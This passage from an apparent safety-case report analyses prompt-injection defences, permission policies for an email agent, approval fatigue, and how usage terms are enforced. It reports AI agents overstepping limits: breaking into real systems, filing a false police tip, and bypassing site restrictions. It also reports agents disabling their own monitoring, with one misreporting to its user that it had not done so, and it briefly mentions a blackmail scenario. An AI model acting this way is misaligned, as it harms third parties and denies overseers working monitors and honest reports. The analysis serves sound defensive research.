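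| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

GPT-4o is an old model, and FIDES did better with the reasoning model o1. The setup also helped the security result somewhat, because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real deployer has to guess where attacks will come from.

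Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a rerun on the banking tasks in which CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. The policies blocked every attack in the completed runs.

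The most likely explanation is that the two parts of the design differ greatly in how much legitimate work they block. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack in the banking suite need a tool call that the plan would never contain. Planning before reading generally defeats those attacks without the need for a data-flow policy. The data-flow policies deal with the rest, but they also block a lot of legitimate work.

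*SPA* (2026), a later design that also plans first, shows this trade-off. Without data-flow rules, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. With them, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the rules rejected plans that used untrusted data in a sensitive tool. A bank might accept that drop to prevent four attacks, but most offices would not.

Other work from 2026 tries to reduce how much these controls limit useful work. *APPA* (2026) gives the agent a permitted way to continue after a refusal. In one set of tests, it completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, while a version of FIDES completed 35.8% to 45.0%. *Sightline* (2026) tackles "label creep", in which restrictive labels spread to data that the sensitive input never influenced. It removed half of the creep, with a miss rate of 3.9%. *CaMeLoT* checks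 the whole plan before any tool runs, including rules about order, such as "no reply goes out before a person approves it", so the agent can repair a bad plan before acting on it.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models while fixing the agent's plan in advance. But rules about data are hard to apply to clicks, because they need tools with a clear meaning, such as "send mail to this address", and a click at a certain point on the screen might log in or delete a file.

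Rules of this kind cannot stop some attacks without also blocking the user's task. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

These tests all measured prompt injection, not blackmail. Designs like CaMeL might still help with blackmail, though their inventors did not have that benefit in mind. The model that chooses the actions never reads the mail, so it would not learn about Kyle's affair or the shutdown at 5 p.m., and the model that reads the mail has no tools. This works only if the steps do not depend on what the mail says. Costa and colleagues found this kind of dependence in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks. For an agent like Alex, whose job is to watch the inbox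 and respond to whatever arrives, the steps almost always depend on the mail.

### A permission policy for the email agent

Here is a short policy for the agent at the dental practice.

```
allow   read_mail(message)         if it is in the reception mailbox
allow   search_records(patient)    until the agent reads outside mail
allow   save_draft(message, text)
ask     reply(message, text)       if it is in the reception mailbox
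allow   alert_manager(message, reason)
                                   if the reason is "urgent",
                                   "unsure" or "objection"
refuse  everything else
```

"Ask" means the reply waits until the receptionist approves it. The reply tool has no field for a recipient, because ordinary code fills in the address of whoever sent the original message. The agent has no shell, and its process can connect only to the model and the practice's own systems. The rule on patient records is based on a monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which withdraws certain tools once the agent has read untrusted content.

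The policy stops the agent from sending mail unsupervised, which was the triggering condition the developer cared about most. It also stops the agent from writing to a stranger, even with the receptionist's approval, unless the stranger wrote first. In the 2025 leak experiment, however, the rival firm had sent an email, so this policy would let the agent draft a reply, and only the receptionist could stop it from being sent.

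The agent cannot open the personnel files, but it can still find a secret in the reception mailbox. Once it reads outside mail, it can no longer look up patient records, but it may still remember what it found earlier. Closing that gap would require a confidentiality label like those FIDES uses.

The agent can also appeal to the manager, although the policy cannot guarantee an answer. Alerts are limited to three preset reasons because the agent could use free text to deliver a threat. The policy does not solve the same problem in the drafts folder, where anyone who opens the folder can read a blackmail note saved as a draft.

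The policy does not remove motives the agent might have for causing harm, such as its assigned goal, news that it will be replaced, or an objection to the work. An agent with one of these motives could still do harm within its permissions, for instance by ignoring an urgent message or drafting a reply with the wrong appointment time. The receptionist might catch the wrong time, but would have no reason to look for a reply that the agent never wrote.

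These limits also block useful work. The agent cannot send appointment reminders, because they start a new conversation. It cannot forward an invoice to the accountant, attach a form, or send anything after the receptionist goes home. The most serious drawback is that it cannot answer a patient who asks when her appointment is, because it loses access to the records when it reads her email.

A narrower tool would fix that last problem by returning only the next appointment of the patient whose registered address matches the sender's. But someone has to write and check that code, and the practice may find it easier to delete the rule.

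## When do technical limits fail, and who can switch them off?

The dental practice can delete its rule on patient records because it owns the code that enforces the rule. Technical enforcement can fail when a deployer loosens a limit, when someone sets one up wrongly without noticing, or when a model acts outside its limits. Good evidence on all three appeared in 2026, though most of it comes from developers reporting on their own products and tests.

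### Limits that nobody set up correctly

The best-documented misconfiguration happened at a developer. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills on closed practice networks, where the model must find a hidden piece of data. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, in six runs. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

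Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in, but that rate is a poor measure of how often the network was open when it should have been closed. The delay in discovery is more worrying. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic went looking in late July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed either. An agent's normal work looks the same whether or not its sandbox is closed, so a dental practice could easily go for years without finding out that its agent's sandbox was open.

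A wider review suggests that bad configuration is more common than a model breaking a sound sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the review, which covered recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own sandbox tools, the review found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

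A model can also break out of its isolation. In the July incident, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic tells its users that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk, and that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read.

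Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had partly changed its mind. Its second investigation found that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while an unreleased research model stopped when it worked this out. The open connection made the break-ins possible, but the model's behavior affected how far they went.

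These tests ran without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's public models, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. That may well be true, but the safeguards would have been a second barrier, stopping the attacks only after the first had failed unnoticed.

### Approval fatigue and the pull of the off switch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which users who must repeatedly approve actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by setting up a sandbox. They could also turn off all the prompts, which the company calls unsafe in most situations.

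Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the most detailed published figures on what users did. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also have approved.

The same article reports a much more informative experiment, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

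Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh reviewers let through more than four in five. Perhaps they did not expect danger, or could not tell what the command would do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with a new product feature. Real users may be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many as these testers, they would still miss more than half.

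The other figures concern people who had stopped the questions from appearing:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.
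- 62% of users had at some point either turned off the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

None of these people broke a rule, because Anthropic provides the settings. Some sessions may also have run inside a virtual machine, where skipping the prompts is less dangerous. The figures therefore show what happens to a safety default when removing it is allowed, easy and quicker than keeping it, not how well people comply with rules. A company with an email agent would have to edit its own code to remove the approval queue, which takes more effort than changing a setting, but it has the same reason to do so. Gusto, one of the customers Anthropic describes, adopted a different kind of check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

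#### What sandboxes and automatic checks change

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because the agent can act freely inside the boundary. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, a session that would have had 100 prompts would have about 16, and the reviewer would never reach the stage at which the testers did worst. But even at their best, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so most of the safety gain must come from what the sandbox blocks without asking anyone.

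Sandboxes also take work to maintain. The deployer has to configure each new capability, and each time they may make a mistake or decide to stop using the sandbox.

Auto mode, the feature Anthropic was promoting, replaces the person with an automated classifier that judges each tool call and tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

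Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model did the grading, and people who choose auto mode may differ from other users or give the agent different work.

A classifier can be wrong, unlike a sandbox rule that refuses all access to a folder. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to find weak points in Claude Code's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge commands in the very sessions where the classifier has blocked the most actions.

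The receptionist at the dental practice might do much better than 13.6%, because an email is easier to understand than a shell command. But nearly all the replies she approves are harmless, so she has little reason to keep reading closely. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Presumably many of the rejected plans weren't dangerous, but just weren't what the user wanted. Still, the gap suggests that people pay attention when a question is worth their time, so the receptionist would probably review messages more carefully if the practice sent her fewer and more unusual ones.

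### Models that act outside their limits

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of agents that, during ordinary work or testing, had gone beyond what their users intended.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers four kinds of action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and getting past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

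In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

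No technical limit failed in Philadelphia, because none applied to submitting forms. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company's admission that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The list of forbidden actions permitted anything Anthropic had not thought to include, a weakness Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in the 1970s.

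*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Anthropic could impose this technical limit because it controlled the tests. Cutting web access would be much harder for a deployer whose product exists to fill in forms on websites.

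The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with a more capable model. In 9 of its 43 runs of a hacking exercise (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The setting was unusual because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards against hacking included in Anthropic's general-release models were off. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

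OpenAI's cases show that AI agents can switch off limits themselves. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In a case discovered three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitor so that the result would match the code it was copying. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

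Both agents considered whether they should preserve the monitoring, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning excessive determination to finish the job, but said it had no satisfying explanation. In several other cases, OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

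Whether the agents wanted to escape notice matters less for the safety case than for judging their character, because the monitors were off either way. The monitors failed one of Anderson's 1972 requirements, that programs must be unable to alter the controls that constrain them. An agent that can edit the code its monitor depends on can remove the monitor by accident, out of excessive zeal, or on purpose.

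Newer models may be better at stopping themselves, but the evidence is limited. The research model that stopped its attack in Anthropic's hacking tests was the newest of the three involved. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that it would need more testing to be confident.

### Barriers and defaults

A safety case can treat a limit as a technical barrier if the deployer has to ask the developer to remove it. A limit that the deployer can remove alone is a default. Software enforces a default while it is on, but the deployer can switch it off. A safety case that relies on a default therefore relies on the deployer to leave it on, even if the argument mentions only software.

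The table sorts common limits this way. It assumes that the deployer has not found a flaw in the limit.

| Limit | Who can switch it off | Barrier or default? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests to the developer's API | The developer | Barrier |
| Blocks on suspended accounts | The developer | Barrier |
| A sandbox on the developer's own servers | The developer | Barrier |
| Filters that a reseller must run with the model | The developer or the reseller | Barrier, if the reseller keeps them on |
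| An approval queue in the deployer's product | The deployer | Default |
| A tool allowlist in the deployer's code | The deployer | Default |
| A sandbox or network filter on the deployer's machines | The deployer | Default |
| Permission prompts and auto mode in Claude Code | The user or the deployer's administrators | Default |
| Filters supplied with downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Default |

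Writing the software that enforces a limit does not by itself give a developer control over it. Anthropic wrote the sandbox in Claude Code, but it runs on the user's machine and the user decides whether to use it. At a large company, an administrator may be able to lock a setting, which makes it a barrier for employees but only a default for the administrator. This protects the company from its staff, but the developer still depends on the administrator to keep the limit on.

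A developer can make a default harder to abandon without making it impossible to remove. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores a user's own rules if they are broad enough to let the agent run anything. The classifier is also never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. But the user's broad rules apply again once the user leaves auto mode, and someone who wants to send the secrets anyway can switch modes or run the command by hand. These restrictions should reduce careless loosening, which is probably the most common kind, but do little to stop a deployer who has decided to remove the limit.

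Barriers can fail as well. Anthropic and its partner left a connection open, and OpenAI's agents removed monitors from OpenAI's own systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its product designs after failures, some of them along network routes it had deliberately allowed. A mistake in a shared barrier can expose every deployer at once. Developers also make exceptions, as when safeguards were off during the UK tests.

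The advantage of a barrier is that its developer can check it by reading the code, attacking the barrier, looking at the logs and keeping a list of the exceptions it has granted. To check a default, the developer would have to know how thousands of other organisations have set it, and the traffic it sees may not reveal this.

A developer can also change a default. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had already chosen something else. The evidence suggests this made most users safer. But if a safety case had assumed that a person approves each command by default, that assumption would have become false for those plans, even though no deployer had done anything.

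For the email agent, software can exclude unsupervised sending more easily than any other triggering condition, but outside the developer's own app, the deployer usually controls the approval queue that does this. The developer could offer a mail tool on its own servers with approval built in, and a careful deployer might choose it. Another deployer could write a tool that sends immediately, so the developer needs that deployer's agreement to keep the queue in place.

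## How do usage policies and operator terms work?

A deployer usually makes its promises by accepting the developer's standard terms, which incorporate the usage policy, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) work this way for individuals, and its terms for schools extend the policy to everyone who uses the service through the school. Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 AI tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and found that all of them had terms.

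### What the documents contain

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to the policy. Some of the policy's bans apply to everyone, including customers who reach Claude through a reseller. Nobody may use Claude to write malware, run fake news outlets or help police decide whom to arrest.

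Anthropic allows some other risky uses under certain conditions. If the model gives someone medical, legal or investment advice, or recommends whether to hire, insure or lend to them, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The deployer must also tell the individual that AI was involved. An insurer can skip the review when it pays a claim in full, but not when it refuses one or pays less.

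Suppose a patient emails the dental practice about a toothache. Under this policy, the agent can tell her the opening hours without anyone checking the reply. If it advises her to double her painkillers, someone trained to judge that advice has to review it first, and a receptionist probably doesn't qualify. So the policy lacks the approval rule that the developer's safety argument needs, and the developer would have to add that rule to its contracts.

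Anthropic requires technical limits for robots and other dangerous equipment. The machine, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. A clause could similarly require an approval queue for email that works independently of the model's output.

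The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* lists bans and conditions together. Customers can't use OpenAI's services for scams, academic dishonesty or political campaigning, and they can't automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and employment without human review. National security work needs OpenAI's approval in advance, according to ConductAtlas' *Usage Policies*.

Meta put its rules for Llama 2, a downloadable model, in the licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) quotes users' promise not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for activities that risk death or injury, including operating heavy machinery.

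The words about "others" make deployers responsible for their users' compliance as well as their own. Anthropic's commercial terms from around April 2024 only asked customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied, so a deployer could meet that standard even if some users broke the rules. The current policy is stricter about agents. It makes deployers responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers, and it bans harassing or humiliating people. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post ran on Claude, which nobody has established, its deployer would now be responsible for that post under the policy, even though the deployer says they neither ordered nor read it.

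### What has changed since 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the shortest, with six. Most of the common bans concerned content. Misinformation and harassment were the most widely banned, each explicitly by 26 developers, while only eight restricted medical advice.

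Anthropic reorganised its policy a few weeks later. It had previously listed "Prohibited Uses" and "Prohibited Business Cases", according to Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024). The June version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), set separate requirements for high-risk uses. In 2025 those requirements applied only when a model's output reached consumers, and not to dealings between businesses, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*. The November 2026 text drops that limit and covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual. The 2025 rule might not have applied to a firm that sells employers software for screening job applicants, but the 2026 rule probably would.

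Conditions on use are more flexible than bans. Klyman worried that Meta's undefined ban on "heavy machinery" could stop a robotics company from using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Anthropic's newer rules would let the company do this if it built in the required safety limits. But conditions are harder to enforce, because the model's output alone rarely shows whether a deployer has met them.

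### How a developer finds a breach

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, detection starts with software that scans the traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's system for preventing misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers check prompts and outputs in real time and block dangerous material. More powerful classifiers review the traffic afterwards, when speed matters less. A block doesn't by itself mean that the customer broke the policy.

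Anthropic manually vets organisations that want access without these filters, checking whether they are legitimate, comply with its policies and protect information well. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked passwords and for "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anyone can report a harmful output by email.

How easily a violation can be detected depends on the rule. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out that a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. They also found that developers had built no safeguards for some of their own rules. Models answered medical, financial and legal questions even though the terms disallowed those uses.

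| Rule | Does the traffic show a breach? | What else could reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| No malware | Often | A victim or a security researcher |
| No phishing | Sometimes | A victim |
| Tell people they are talking to an AI | Not reliably, since the notice may be on the deployer's website | Opening the product and looking |
| Qualified review of medical advice | No | A complaint, or the deployer's records |
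| Human approval of every email | No | The approval log, or an email that nobody approved |
| Safety limits built into a machine | No | An inspection or an accident |

The most useful tool for enforcing the approval rule is probably a right to request information about compliance. The 2024 commercial terms required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests of this kind. Under a similar clause, a developer could ask the dental practice for a month of approval records and compare them with the emails its agent sent. If the practice had deleted the approval queue, it would have to falsify the records to hide that.

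Zero-retention access removes later review of traffic and leaves only the real-time filters. Both banks and small firms use this option. Nexcur, a company whose services include cybersecurity and marketing, records in its *Anthropic review log* (2026) that it uses zero retention for client work wherever Anthropic's API supports it. It also identifies security work in particular as needing continued attention under the usage policy. The firm appears conscientious, but Anthropic would have little stored traffic it could use to check.

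With downloaded weights, the developer has no traffic to read at all.

### What happens next

Anthropic can respond to a suspected breach by warning the customer, throttling its access (slowing or capping its requests), suspending its access or ending the service. The warning is a new option; ConductAtlas records that the previous version started with throttling.

Anthropic can impose these sanctions on suspicion, without going to court. Its commercial terms disclaim liability for anything a customer loses through a suspension, including profits, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas. A company whose only product is an email agent could therefore lose a week of business because of a false alarm. This gives customers reason to fear suspension, though a developer that suspended many innocent customers would soon lose the others.

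Terminating a customer's access works only if the customer stays out. Anthropic's policy forbids returning through a new account or someone else's, but Anthropic can enforce this only if it recognises the customer. When customers buy access through a reseller, the reseller may have to enforce the policy, and it may also sell models with quite different rules. Klyman found that Anthropic's policy agreed on less than 60% of the restrictions with the policies of six other developers on Amazon's cloud, and saw little evidence that resellers had built the means to enforce each developer's policy separately.

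It is hard to find out how often developers use these powers. According to Klyman, Google disclosed in 2024 that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Its customers may have followed the policy, or Google may not have looked for violations, or it may have handled them under other rules.

Strict enforcement can also hinder safety research, because researchers often have to provoke bad behavior to study it. None of seven major developers had given them a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

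### Would a court enforce the terms?

As a last resort, a developer can sue over a breach of its use restrictions, but as of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court for damages or an injunction. They suspect developers have held back for fear of losing.

Usage policies and operator terms depend first on whether a contract exists. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking "I agree", but not "browsewrap" terms, which are posted on a website and claim to bind every visitor. Terms that appear beside a sign-in button fall in between. Most developers can establish a contract without much trouble.

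Developers may not own what they are trying to control. Copyright requires a human author, so a model's output is mostly unprotected. The weights are numbers produced by an automated process, and a court could well treat them as purely functional and therefore outside copyright too. The code that runs a model is probably protected, but users can easily replace it.

A contract can normally restrict things that nobody owns. In the US, however, federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright claims. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own, sued Google for copying them from its site in breach of its terms. A federal appeals court held that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2024 a California judge rejected the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts, reasoning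 in part that X was building a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. Other appeals courts have been much more willing to enforce such contracts.

Under this reasoning, some terms are far more vulnerable than others. Henderson and Lemley expect a ban on using a model's output to train a competitor to fare worst, because it is mostly about copying. They think "responsible use" terms have a better chance, especially if they are specific and have little to do with copying. A rule that a person must approve every email fits that description. The judge in X's case also said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so a large deployer that signed an individual agreement would find it harder to rely on his ruling.

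Even a developer with a valid claim might win little. If the dental practice's agent sends a correct appointment time without approval, the developer has no loss that a court could easily value. A court could order the practice to restore the queue, but the developer could already have cut off the practice's access.

In a partial reply, Newman and Sawicki emphasise that US courts treat online terms as contracts, and they cite an earlier article by Lemley himself to show that courts uphold clickwrap. Henderson and Lemley accept this, so the dispute is about which terms courts will enforce. Newman and Sawicki also cite research suggesting that even legally void terms can intimidate people. They consider this a harm to consumers, but it helps a developer who hopes that deployers will keep an approval queue. Klyman likewise expects companies to comply with many terms because they worry about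 the legal risk, whether or not a court would side with the developer.

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a developer can also refuse to serve a customer without winning any of these arguments. For a hosted model, the legal doubts therefore matter less than the difficulty of detecting a breach. They matter most for downloaded weights, because the developer cannot cut off access to them.

### Licences for downloadable models

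A behavioral-use licence lets people download a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. Examples include BigScience's licence for BLOOM and Meta's licence for Llama 2, which more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried by 2024, according to Klyman. Models under these licences are not "open source" by the usual definition, because open-source licences cannot restrict how people use the software.

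Such licences rely on copyright. Anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, even if they have never dealt with the owner, so the owner can attach conditions. If copyright does not cover the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer must rely on an ordinary contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

Suppose Ana clicks "agree", downloads a model, trains it further to handle email and uploads the result without the licence. Ben builds an email agent from Ana's copy and puts no limits on what it sends. The developer may have a claim against Ana for leaving out the licence, but Ben never agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley say people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Klyman also reports the objection that these licences do not oblige Ana to enforce the restrictions against Ben even when she passes them on.

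The licence for Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image generators, bans uses that harass people, which would cover fake sexual images of them. People made such images with the models anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no case of a developer suing them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but a city attorney can do that without relying on a developer's licence.

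Klyman found that developers of open models banned slightly more uses on average than developers of closed models (24.5 compared with 20). One possible reason is that developers give up little by banning a use when nobody can enforce the ban. The numbers vary so much within each group that the difference may not be meaningful, but a long list of bans is poor evidence that a developer controls how its model is used.

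California has tried to strengthen licences by law. Its AI Transparency Act obliges certain developers to require, by contract, that licensees preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Because the 96 hours begin only when the developer learns of the removal, the deadline has little effect if the developer has no way to find out.

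### When does a deployer comply?

Economists' standard account of deterrence gives a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance that the developer detects a breach within a year and punishes it, *S* the cost of the sanction to the deployer, and *G* what the deployer gains in a year by breaking the rule. A deployer that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *S* > *G*.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the receptionist spends half an hour a day approving replies, which costs the dental practice $2,500 a year. Losing the model would cost the practice $10,000 in disruption and switching to a competitor's model, so it complies only if *p* is above 25%. If the developer can see the traffic but not the approval queue, *p* might be more like 2%. The expected sanction is then $200, and deleting the queue saves the practice a net $2,300 a year.

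With only a 2% chance of detection, the developer would need a sanction worth more than $125,000 to deter the practice. Cutting off access cannot cost the practice that much, because it can rent another model. A software firm that sells email agents to hundreds of practices has more to lose. If a ban would cost the firm $1 million and skipping the queue gains it $50,000 a year, it breaks even at a 5% chance of punishment. Contractual pressure therefore probably works best on firms that sit between the developer and the end users, provided the developer is willing to lose a big customer.

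Warnings weaken deterrence. If the first detected violation brings only a warning, a deployer can knowingly break the rule until the warning arrives and then stop, having lost almost nothing. But a warning is the right response to a deployer that did not know the rule existed, and there may be many such deployers.

The formula assumes that the deployer knows the rule. Newman and Sawicki cite a large 2014 study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms. Companies with lawyers surely do better, and Nexcur keeps a dated log of the documents it has reviewed. But a dental practice that bought its agent from a software firm may never have seen the developer's policy, in which case the threat of enforcement cannot deter it.

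Deployers can also disagree in good faith about what a rule means. After OpenAI rewrote its policy in October 2025, viral posts claimed that it had banned ChatGPT from giving medical and legal information. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that OpenAI's executives replied that the model's behavior had not changed. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes how Anthropic had to clarify in February 2026 how its consumer terms applied to outside agents such as OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Shambaugh. The phrase "meaningfully review" is also open to interpretation, since a receptionist who skims two hundred replies a day may sincerely believe that she is reviewing them.

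The formula also leaves out reasons to comply. A dentist does not want patients to receive threats or wrong advice, whatever the developer's contract says, and would suffer locally if they did. Klyman also notes that most users have no interest in doing what the policies forbid. In a larger company, following a rule can become a habit. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, told clients to respond to the 2025 changes by updating their internal policies and training staff continuously. An employee trained that way may keep checking the model's advice for years without estimating the odds of getting caught.

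### What contracts can reach that software cannot

Even with detection this weak, software can't replace contracts for many important rules, because those rules depend on facts outside the model's inputs and outputs. For example, a letter about a tenant's rights is acceptable if a lawyer has checked it, but it is a breach if a landlord's chatbot sends it unchecked. Similarly, code for breaking into a server is legitimate if the server's owner asked for the test. Because the text is the same in either case, a filter has to block both uses or allow both. A contract can set rules based on who is using the output and why, and it can make the deployer, who knows these facts, responsible for complying.

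Providers can also change contracts quickly. ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's latest policy on October 21, three weeks before it took effect, and Anthropic says it emails customers when the policy changes. Newman and Sawicki found that the overwhelming majority of the terms they studied let the provider, but not the user, make changes at any time. If a new experiment showed that agents misbehave when they can send mail unsupervised, Anthropic could, within weeks, require human approval for outgoing mail without retraining a model or changing a deployer's code. Each deployer would still have to read the notice, build an approval queue and keep it switched on.

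## How often do deployers keep to the terms?

A developer that adds an approval rule to its terms needs to estimate how many deployers will follow it. The best published evidence covers other rules, mainly those on what a chatbot may be used for and which legal text must accompany a model. Breach rates range from 0.27% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose their samples and defined a breach.

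### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI lets anyone make a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, by writing instructions for it, uploading documents and connecting it to outside services. The builder is then a deployer and can publish the GPT in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI reviews GPTs before publication, so an audit of the store mostly finds breaches that the review missed.

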